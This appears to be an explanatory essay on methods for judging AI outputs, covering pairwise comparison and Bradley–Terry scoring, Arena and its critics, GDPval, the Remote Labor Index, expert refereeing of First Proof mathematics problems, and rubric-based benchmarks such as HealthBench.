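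*Comparative Judgement*, by the English exam board AQA, cites a review in which the reliability of scores from comparative judgement ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Scores from examiners using a mark scheme are usually less reliable. But in comparative judgement many judges see each script, and ordinary marks would also be more reliable if they were averaged over many examiners. A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of examiners' time.

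The company also uses language models as judges. No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?* explains that the company stopped asking a model to mark scripts directly and now asks it for thousands of comparisons, which teachers check by making their own. AI makes 90% of the judgements and people make 10%, which is enough for people to see every essay twice. For a class of 30 essays, people make 30 of the 300 comparisons. The company estimates that this takes them six minutes, compared with two hours for traditional marking. That is 12 seconds per comparison, which is very little time to read two essays.

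According to No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, human error explains all the really big disagreements between people and AI in nearly 200,000 pieces of writing. This is encouraging, but the company sells the service and decided for itself who was wrong. Mistakes that the AI and the teachers both made would also not show up as disagreements. Researchers at the University of Cambridge (2026) were less favourable about AI marking of undergraduate work, warning that relying heavily on it would make grades more uniform, undervalue brilliant essays and reward style over sound academic judgement. Both findings could be right, because substance may matter more in a university essay than in a child's story.

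### The Bradley–Terry model

Most AI leaderboards based on comparisons use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a single number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

When the strengths are equal, exp(0) = 1 and each side wins half the time. Rearranging the formula gives the gap in strength from the win rate P:

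a − b = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose A wins 75% of its comparisons with B. The odds are 3 to 1, so the gap is ln 3 = 1.10. Many leaderboards convert this gap to Elo points, from Arpad Elo's rating system for chess. A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, so odds of 3 to 1 correspond to 400 × log₁₀ 3 = 191 points.

| Win rate | Gap in strength | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 14 |
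| 55% | 0.20 | 35 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 382 |

The model can also predict the result of a comparison that nobody has made. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the two gaps in strength add up to 2.20, so A should beat C 90% of the time. If A and C are then compared and A wins only 80% of the time, no set of strengths fits all three results exactly. The software then finds the strengths that make the observed results as likely as possible.

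*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains why leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model instead of a simple average of win rates. An average counts a win over a weak opponent as much as a win over a strong one, and is fair only if every model plays every other. The Bradley–Terry model avoids both problems if the comparisons are an unbiased sample, a chain of comparisons links every pair of models, and preferences are transitive (if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C).

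### Circular preferences and divided groups

Transitivity can fail even when every judge is consistent. For example, report A might be the most accurate, B might have the best layout and C might be the shortest. If a third of readers rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

If all pairs are compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives the reports equal strengths and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although one report in each pair actually wins 67% of the time. If A and B are compared more often than the other pairs, the model ranks A first, even though most readers prefer C to A. An evaluator can detect the problem by comparing each pair's predicted and observed win rates, but no single ranking can describe these preferences.

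A single score can also hide differences between groups of voters. Suppose 60% of voters are casual users who choose model A over model B nine times in ten, and the other 40% are specialists who choose B nine times in ten. A wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the votes, which gives it a lead of 56 Elo points. Casual users strongly prefer A and specialists strongly prefer B, but the score makes A look slightly better for everyone. If the proportions of the two groups were reversed, B would lead by 56 points, even though neither model had changed. Publishing separate rankings for each group, or for each kind of task, avoids this problem when there are enough votes.

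### Public voting on Arena

The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023. A visitor types any prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for one of them or declares a tie. Arena's operators fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Visitors write new prompts every day, so models have no fixed answer key to memorise, and the prompts can cover uses that no benchmark designer thought of.

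The votes show what visitors like, which may differ from what is correct. Few people will check a long technical answer line by line, and longer responses with headings and lists tend to win more votes. In 2024 the operators introduced a correction called style control, which adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula. In simplified form:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = (a − b) + γz

Here z is the difference in style, such as how much longer A's response is than B's, and the weight γ is estimated from the votes. The strengths a and b then describe how A and B would compare if their responses had the same length and formatting. The correction can wrongly discount a longer answer that is better because it contains more information, and it doesn't account for flattery or a confident tone. Language models that act as graders have similar biases.

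A high rank on Arena is valuable publicity, so developers have a reason to tune models for it. In April 2025 Meta reached second place with an unreleased version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation. Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their rules.

Singh and colleagues published a wider critique the same month, using data on two million comparisons and 243 models. They found that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. This violates the assumption that the comparisons are an unbiased sample, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high.

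To demonstrate the effect, the team secretly submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If the margins are 95% intervals, the luckiest of 27 identical copies would score a little over 20 points too high on average. A lead of that size over an equal model implies a win rate of only 53%, but it is enough to gain several places on a crowded leaderboard. The gain is larger when the versions differ in quality, though part of it then reflects a better version. The paper is unclear about how much larger, because one passage gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in its simulation and another gives about 50 points for 20 versions.

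The unequal access to data may matter more. Companies receive the prompts that visitors send to their models. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with public weights together received 29.7%. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on data mixtures and found that raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but gave little benefit on other tasks. A company with plenty of Arena data can therefore raise its model's place on the leaderboard without improving the model much on other tasks.

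Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to visitors, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. If Arena stops showing old models before visitors have compared them with enough new ones, the two groups' relative scores become unreliable.

The team disclosed in the paper that several of its members worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. Arena's operators disputed many of the findings. They replied that any developer could test models before release and that it wasn't unfair for one developer to submit more of them than another, but they agreed to revise how the site chooses models for comparison. Singh and colleagues had asked for further changes, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a published limit on private versions, such as three at a time. The selection effect would also shrink if Arena scored the released model only on votes cast after private testing.

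### GDPval

Arena's voters are anonymous and may know nothing about the subject of a prompt. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark instead uses experienced professionals, who compare a model's work with that of another professional in the same occupation. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and property management. The team chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages within the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP.

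Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable produced by the professional, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. The published results come from 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. These tasks took the professionals an average of nearly seven hours per task.

To grade a model, an expert in the occupation receives the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Comparisons took over an hour on average, so grading one model takes about as many hours as one person works in a year.

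The experts did not know which deliverable came from a model, but they could sometimes guess. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. An expert who recognised a model's work might have judged it more harshly or more kindly, and we can't tell which from the study.

The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Because this figure includes ties, equality with the professionals would require more than 50%. If 10% of comparisons end in ties, for example, two equally good competitors will each win 45% and so win or tie 55%. Epoch AI, which tracks the results, therefore distinguishes between the share of wins and the share of wins plus ties. OpenAI's public leaderboard shows both.

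Overall verdicts also combine qualities that a buyer might want to judge separately. Claude did best on appearance, such as the layout of slides, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy and lost mainly because of poor formatting. Over half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. The team prompted the model to look at its files before submitting them, which removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. An accountant who only needed correct figures would have gained little from that improvement.

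### What 71% agreement means

Because expert grading is expensive, OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. To measure its agreement with the experts, the team scored each verdict 1 if it favored the model's work, 0 if it favored the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement on a deliverable is 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Agreement averaged 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between the automated grader and an expert.

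Neither figure corrects for chance. Patwardhan and colleagues say statistics such as Cohen's kappa are less directly applicable to ordered scores, but weighted kappa can handle them. Two graders who assigned verdicts at random in the same proportions would agree at least 50% of the time on this measure. The experts' chance-corrected agreement is therefore at most (0.708 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.42, and the automated grader's is at most about 0.31. The five-point difference between the two raw figures is about a quarter of the 21 points by which the experts' agreement exceeds 50%.

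A simple model shows what this noise does to a win rate. Suppose that one deliverable in each pair is truly better, and that every expert independently picks it with the same probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so q² + (1 − q)² = 0.708, which gives q = 0.82. By the same reasoning, the automated grader picks the better deliverable about 74% of the time. If a model's work is truly better in a share w of comparisons, its measured win rate will be

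qw + (1 − q)(1 − w)

Random grading errors pull a model's measured win rate towards 50%. If two models had true win rates of 40% and 50%, they would score about 44% and 50% with the experts and 45% and 50% with the automated grader, so the ten-point gap would shrink to about six and five points respectively. These estimates are rough, because experts may disagree when neither deliverable is truly better.

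More comparisons make the measured win rate more precise, but the number of tasks, 220, limits how precise it can get. If all 1,980 comparisons were independent, the standard error of a model's win rate would be about 1.1 percentage points. If the nine comparisons for each task always gave the same result, it would be about 3.4 points. The true figure is between the two, so a two-point gap between models is weak evidence that one is better, while a ten-point gap is much harder to explain by chance.

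Averaging also can't remove errors that are all in the same direction. The automated grader agreed least with the experts on outputs from capable OpenAI models, which may mean that GPT-5 favours work resembling its own. Both kinds of agreement were highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. The grader is therefore most useful for large differences and least reliable when models are close, which is when developers most need it. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

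The models in the original study are now well out of date, but evaluators can still use the benchmark by comparing new models' deliverables with a strong model's instead of a professional's. In Artificial Analysis's version, GDPval-AA v2, Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861 Elo points in mid-2026, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. It led Claude Fable 5 by over 100 points, which predicts a win in about 64% of comparisons between the two. The Elo score can't be compared directly with the earlier 47.6%, because converting it to a win rate against professionals would require a score for professionals on the same scale.

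### Whether either output is good enough

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two models' scores, so adding 1,000 points to every score would not change its predictions. A model that wins 75% of its comparisons could therefore produce excellent or poor writing, depending on the quality of its opponents' writing.

Comparing every model with a professional, as GDPval does, gives the scores a fixed reference point but doesn't fully solve the problem, because a losing deliverable could be usable or dangerous. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covered harmful errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the professional's.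 The remaining half or so called the work usable but weaker.

The two kinds of judgement can rank models differently. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by Artificial Analysis, scores each deliverable against written requirements and also compares deliverables in pairs. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 led Claude Fable 5.2 in the comparisons by 1,800 points to 1,785, although Fable met the requirements more often. The 15-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 52%, so graders on this test preferred the two models almost equally often. A buyer with strict requirements would have reason to choose Fable.

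The leading model may also fall short of what an employer needs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of its general capabilities index.

### Work that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests directly whether a model's work is good enough to be paid for. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. Each project includes the client's brief, any input files and the work the professional delivered.

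Three human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's. They decide whether it satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The majority decides, and the share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. The team first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional.

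In October 2025 the best system, an AI agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, equivalent to six of the 240 projects. Many of the failures were obvious, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The evaluators agreed on acceptance 94.4% of the time. But nearly everything failed, so agreement by chance was also very high. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree on 95% of them. If each accepted 5%, they would still agree on 90.5%. The figure is weak evidence that evaluators could recognise acceptable work. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as deliverables became more complex, but they checked every deliverable that the evaluators had marked as a success.

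The systems almost always failed, so the automation rate could hardly distinguish one from another. To measure progress despite this, the team also asked evaluators which of two AI deliverables was closer to being acceptable, and calculated Elo scores with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, which implies that Manus would win 64% of comparisons between the two. Evaluators' verdicts (one, the other or equal) matched 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices, and directly contradicted each other only 5.9% of the time.

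Automation rates then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3%. With 240 projects, the standard error of the top score is about 2.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain its lead.

Some of the rise since 2025 comes from a better setup for the models. For the July results, each model had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second AI agent criticised each draft for the model to revise. This setup resembles how a company would use the models, but it makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the models themselves.

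The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The team adjusted the judge's threshold until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as people had, and then applied it to two new ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

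In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. The model made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D design was crude and misshapen. A judge that looks only at the picture would accept work the client couldn't use. To notice the flaws, a judge has to open the design in the right software and inspect it, which AI agents still do poorly.

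## Expert referees and written rubrics

A pairwise comparison shows which of two outputs is better, but many decisions depend on whether a single output is good. An evaluator can ask experts in the field to judge it, using either their own sense of quality or a rubric written beforehand.

### Judging without criteria

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile published the consensual assessment technique, a way of measuring creativity in things such as collages. Because nobody can list in advance the features that make a collage creative, Amabile defined a product as creative to the extent that people familiar with the field independently agree that it is.

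The judges work independently and are not trained to apply a common standard. Each judge sees the products in a different random order and rates them relative to one another rather than against the best work ever made. The judges also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that the researcher can check whether the creativity ratings are distinct from judgments of how well made the products are.

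Researchers can measure agreement among judges with Cronbach's alpha, treating each judge as an item on a questionnaire. Three judges whose ratings correlate at 0.5 on average give an alpha of 0.75, and ten judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.25 on average give 0.77. A large panel, like a long questionnaire, can therefore produce a stable average even when its members agree only weakly with one another.

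High agreement is evidence that the judges are responding to something in the products and not to passing moods, but it doesn't show what that something is. Judges who trained at the same schools may share fashionable tastes, and the next generation may find their favourite collages dull. Amabile's definition also rules out a creative work whose merit all the experts miss, which is a worry with models that can produce work unlike anything the experts have seen.

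The random order matters because a judge's standard can drift. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes judging eight of the 234 entries to a three-day competition on AI incidents. Schipper wrote down what to look for before starting, but later checked the scores with a script and found that the standard had slipped by three quarters of a level. If several judges read the entries in the same order and all became more lenient, they would all give later entries higher marks, and the researcher would mistake this shared drift for agreement about quality.

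### Proofs that only specialists can check

A mathematical proof is either valid or not, so referees judging one have a more definite question to agree on than when they judge creativity. They still have to read the proof, because a model may find one that the problem setter doesn't know.

The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but have not yet published. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) presented the first ten problems in February 2026 and posted encrypted solutions, each about five pages or less. They set no formal grading scheme, explaining that a human expert would have to assess each answer because a question could have several valid proofs or counterexamples.

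Anyone could try the First Proof problems for a week, and mathematicians then discussed the attempts on a message board. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, the organisers soon found that some attempts were nearly impossible to check, and that they couldn't always tell how much of the work an AI had done without a mathematician's guidance.

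The mathematician Daniel Litt estimated in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models had together solved about eight of the problems but also produced thousands of pages of "garbage". Some attempts cited a published result as if it were stronger than it is, and others had a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. OpenAI reports in *First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had thought its model's proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

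An evaluator who recruits several experts also needs a rule for combining their verdicts. In *RMA* (2026), which tests a system for research mathematics on the first batch, at least three experts assessed each problem. The study counted a solution as correct if all of them accepted it, incorrect if all rejected it, and inconclusive if they disagreed.

Suppose that three experts judge independently and each is right 90% of the time. They will unanimously accept 73% of valid proofs and 0.1% of invalid ones, and their verdict on nearly all the other valid proofs will be split and therefore inconclusive. A majority vote would accept 97% of valid proofs, but also 2.8% of invalid ones. In practice, the risk of accepting an invalid proof is greater under either rule, because if one expert misses a well-hidden mistake, the others are likely to miss it too.

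### Blind refereeing in four grades

For the next batch, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists as referees, three for each problem. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four systems. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt per problem. The others were harnesses, programs that call one or more models many times to plan, write and check a proof. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems, with no human help.

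The organisers gave each system's solutions a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, to hide where they came from. At least two referees read each solution, most of them during a two-day meeting at Harvard in June 2026, and recommended one of four grades:

- "Essentially flawless" meant that any remaining disagreements were about style.
- "Minor revisions" meant that the solution had a few errors that were easy to correct.
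- "Major revisions" meant that repairing a flaw would take significant work.
- "Reject" meant that the strategy was not clearly salvageable.

Some referees were unsure where minor revisions ended and major ones began. The organisers told them to call a revision minor if they would trust a mathematician from the field to correct the error and would not need to check the correction. They also ruled that a correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. An editorial board then read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict.

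| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Errors in OpenAI's service prevented ProofCouncil from answering one problem, which left 39 solutions. The board placed 17 of them in the top two grades, and seven of the ten problems had at least one such solution. ProofCouncil, which relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, did best, with top-two grades on six problems. *ProofCouncil* (2026) puts the system's cost at about $350 per problem, compared with about $12 for a single query.

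Before choosing the problems, the organisers had the contributors try them on several models for up to 30 minutes each. None of the models solved any of the final ten. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this filter favours problems that models fail to solve, but it is less likely to favour faulty ones because an expert had refereed each contributor's own proof.

### What the referees found

Problem 3 shows why the referees could not simply compare a solution with the contributors' answer. It concerns a list of weights that add up to 1. Each weight is kept with probability p, independently of the others, so the total kept is p on average. The task is to find every value of p for which, whatever the weights are, the total kept is at least p with probability at least p.

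The contributors had proved the inequality for every p up to 10^−46, using a connection with a nearly 40-year-old conjecture. ProofCouncil missed that connection, but it proved the inequality for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The result for 2/k appeared to be new, and all three referees recommended minor revisions. Both answers are correct for the values of p they cover, but they have very little in common.

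On problem 5, by contrast, grading only the final answer would have been too generous. The problem is to determine whether a certain random process has at most one invariant distribution, meaning one that stays the same as the process runs. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both correctly answered that it does. The referees called ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless. It differed from the contributors' proof and established a stronger intermediate result. The referees rejected ChatGPT's proof because it cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble finding this error.

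Where the referees disagreed, they usually chose neighbouring grades. On one solution to problem 1, one referee recommended minor revisions and another found it essentially flawless. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 led to a longer debate because it relied on a "fact" wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but could not settle whether the gap called for major revisions or rejection. The board rejected the solution.

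This agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than it would be in Amabile's method, because the referees were not fully independent. They could ask one another mathematical questions, though they were told to make up their own minds. Such conversations help referees find errors but can also spread one person's mistake. The contributors had also suggested the referees for their own problems. Richard Schwartz, who contributed problem 2, seems to have refereed it himself, since one referee complained that a solution had not cited "mine", and the missing paper was Schwartz's. A contributor may be inclined to look for the argument they already know, although Schwartz had written beforehand that a correct solution unlike the known one would be very impressive.

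The complaint about citations was fair. Several solutions to problem 2 followed Schwartz's paper closely, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without proper credit. A journal would probably have rejected such a paper at once, but three of the solutions received "minor revisions" because their mathematics was correct and the rules did not allow a lower grade. A reader who sees only the grade can't tell a small mathematical slip from what would count as plagiarism in a person.

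The contributors had also described the difficulty of their problems before anyone saw the AI solutions, but these descriptions were a poor guide to how the systems performed. Problem 6 had taken two mathematicians four to five months, yet two of the three systems that answered it produced essentially flawless proofs. The contributors of problem 8 thought an advanced graduate student could solve it, but no system did. Ten problems are too few to establish a pattern, but a grader should be wary of assuming that a proof is wrong because people found the problem hard.

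If all 30 referees attended both days of the meeting, they spent about 60 working days on 39 solutions, or one and a half days on each. That much expert time is worth far more than the $117 it cost to produce ChatGPT's ten solutions. The method therefore suits occasional tests with a few important problems, not the daily comparisons developers make while training a model.

### Penalties for wrong proofs

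The organisers changed the scoring for the next test, in October 2026. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the referees scored correctness, exposition (clarity of writing) and attribution (credit to earlier work) separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1. A wrong solution could receive a negative score, while a blank or openly partial solution received 0. A solution passed if the referees' average correctness score was at least 0.5, which allowed for small, easily fixed errors.

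| System | Main models | Problems passed, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | One query per problem | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (public weights) | 0 |

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that the new rule accounts for the work of reading a wrong proof. Suppose a right proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and a system assigns probability p to its proof being right. The expected score is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so submitting the proof is worthwhile only if p is greater than one half.

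Siege, which Anthropic supplied, made the most obvious use of this option. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), it declined to submit five of the ten problems and passed three of the other five. But the most widely quoted result is the number of problems passed, in which a blank counts the same as a wrong proof. A developer who cares only about that number should submit everything, so the penalty can discourage bad proofs only if people also look at the average scores.

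The separate scores revealed weaknesses that the pass count did not. First Proof (2026) reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition, even though nine of the ten were correct. Bad writing is less of a problem for a mathematician who only wants to know whether a statement is true than for one who wants to build on the argument.

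ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run and GPT-6 Astra cost $36, so ProofCouncil's two additional passes cost over $900 each. Humanize cost about $2,000, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. First Proof plans to test systems with public weights separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

GPT-6 Astra passed seven problems, two more than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had in June. First Proof says that ProofCouncil also improved by two, which implies that it had passed seven earlier, but the editorial decisions show six. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave the earlier total as "six or seven". The extra problem may be the one that ProofCouncil could not answer because of technical errors, which the organisers thought it would plausibly have passed.

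There is much other evidence that models improved over the summer, but ten problems are too few to measure the improvement. If each problem is an independent trial, the difference between five passes and seven has a standard error of about two problems. The problems and scoring rules also changed between the two batches, and Jiang and colleagues advise against combining them into a single success rate. They disclose that nine of their survey's authors worked on the UCLA harness.

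### How a rubric produces a score

A panel of referees can't read thousands of responses, but experts can write down what they would look for and leave the marking to other people or to a program. In a typical rubric, each criterion carries a number of points, and criteria that describe faults carry negative points. The score is

(points for the good features present − deductions for the faults present) / (total points available for good features)

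Suppose that an airline has cancelled a student's evening flight to Lyon. The student has an exam there at nine the next morning, pastes the airline's notice and the exam board's letter into a chat, and asks what to do. An expert in travel writes this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains how to rebook with the airline | 5 |
| Suggests an overnight train or coach | 4 |
| Explains how to get a refund | 3 |
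| Advises the student to keep receipts | 2 |
| Invents a departure time | −6 |

One model's answer explains rebooking, suggests a train and mentions receipts, which earns 11 of the 14 points, or 79%. Another covers all four topics but includes a made-up train time, so it scores (14 − 6) / 14 = 57%. A third answer would help the student most, but it scores 3 / 14 = 21%. It points out that, according to the exam board's letter, candidates can switch until midnight to any other exam centre, including one in the student's own city. It also explains how to switch and how to get a refund for the flight.

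The expert could fix the rubric by adding ten points for noticing the other exam centre. The best response would then score 13 / 24 = 54%, and the one that scored 79% would fall to 46%. The two responses would be in the right order, but the best one would still get little more than half marks because it leaves out trains and rebooking, which the student no longer needs. Adding up points works best when each good feature is valuable regardless of what else the response contains.

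### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, applies this kind of scoring to 5,000 conversations about health. A group of 262 physicians who had practised across 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on how important the physicians considered it. For example, a response can gain points for advising emergency care when the symptoms warrant it and lose points for stating a dangerous dose. A language model decides which criteria the response meets.

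Most of the criteria apply to only one conversation, so they depend on what the physicians who wrote them thought to include. OpenAI also published HealthBench Consensus, a smaller set of conversations with 34 more general criteria. It attached a criterion to a conversation only if several physicians agreed it was relevant. Physicians can agree that a response should express uncertainty but disagree about whether a particular sentence does. Physicians who marked the same responses often disagreed, so OpenAI compared its model grader with a range of physicians rather than with a single correct mark.

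OpenAI also asked physicians to write their own responses. Without help from AI, they scored well below the best models of the time. The models may have given better advice, but the scores alone don't show that a patient would be better off with a model. Physicians tend to write briefly, and a response can earn points only for what it mentions. A long response that covers every likely criterion therefore has an advantage, unless the rubric deducts enough for padding.

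### Conditions that a response must meet

In an additive rubric, enough good features can make up for a serious fault. The response with the invented train scored 57%, although a student who relied on it might have been stranded at a station overnight. An evaluator can prevent this by making some criteria blocking conditions, so that a response that violates any of them fails regardless of the points it earns elsewhere.

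For FrontierCode, a software benchmark that the company Cognition released in June 2026 and updated in October, project maintainers write the criteria, including blocking conditions, that determine whether they would merge a change. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected over 40% of the AI-written patches that passed the automatic tests, so their criteria should catch faults that tests miss.

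Cognition claims that FrontierCode misclassifies fewer changes than earlier benchmarks. This is plausible, but Cognition sells coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in which qualities a coding benchmark rewards. In the most convincing check, maintainers who had no part in writing the criteria would review a random sample of changes without seeing the scores, and an independent group would count the disagreements in both directions.

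An unreasonable criterion also does more harm when it is a blocking condition, because a good response then fails instead of losing a few points. For instance, a maintainer who forbids any new dependency on outside software would reject a change that replaced 500 lines of fragile code with a well-tested library, even if it was the best solution proposed.

### Predicting the merits instead of the answer

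Writing a rubric doesn't require predicting the right answer, as writing an answer key does, but it does require predicting what will be good about the responses. The student's travel problem shows how that prediction can fail. The risk is greatest for the outputs most worth finding, because an original response is likely to have merits that nobody thought to list. A rubric can also be too lenient, as the Remote Labor Index found with some designs.

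Rubric writers often base their criteria on one good answer and can mistake its incidental features for requirements. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) gives an example from a comparison between AI-written proofs and those in Thomas Heath's edition of Euclid. Experts reviewed 29 proofs that a model grader had marked as wrong and found three correct. The three were proofs of two propositions about square numbers. The grader had penalised them for leaving out cubes, which Heath's proofs cover but the propositions don't mention.

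One remedy is to write criteria general enough to cover solutions nobody has thought of. *PACE* (2026) grades proofs from 0 to 7 with a scheme that graders fix for each problem before seeing any proofs. A complete and correct solution earns 7 by any valid route, and a proof of the main result with small, repairable gaps earns 5 or 6. This protects original proofs but gives the grader little help in deciding whether a proof is complete and correct. The more general the criteria, the more the score depends on the grader's own expertise, and at the extreme the rubric becomes something like First Proof's four grades.

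The choice also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. *QEDBench* (2026) has two rubrics for its university-level problems. One follows the marking of an undergraduate course and focuses on its textbook's definitions. The other is for judging whether the proof is fundamentally correct, given a reader with expert knowledge of the field. A short proof that relies on an advanced theorem could do badly on the first rubric and well on the second. A teacher has good reason to use the first, since students are supposed to learn the textbook method, while a researcher who needs the result would prefer the second.

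A more detailed alternative is to write a separate rubric for each known approach. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) groups a problem's reference solutions by approach and prepares a rubric for each group. A grader then marks each new proof with the rubric for the approach it follows. The same rubrics apply to every model, which keeps the scores comparable. This works well when the reference solutions include all the main approaches, but a proof that uses a new one has no suitable rubric.

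### Criteria drift

Evaluators can also settle the criteria after seeing some outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals use a tool for evaluating a language model's outputs and found that people tend to do this anyway. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their ideas about the criteria, an effect the researchers call criteria drift. Participants added criteria when they saw unexpected faults and reinterpreted existing ones when they met borderline cases.

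This kind of drift differs from the slipping standard that Schipper noticed, where a judge becomes more lenient after hours of reading without learning anything about the reports. Here, an evaluator reads the third response to the student and realises that the exam board's letter matters. That is a discovery about the task, and a rubric that ignores it would be worse.

Improving the rubric makes scores harder to compare. When the travel expert added ten points for the other exam centre, the first response's score fell from 79% to 46%, although its text was the same. An evaluator who used the old rubric for last month's models and the new one for this month's would report a change in ability that was caused by the rubric. To avoid this, the evaluator has to mark the old responses again with the new rubric, which is possible only if somebody has kept them.

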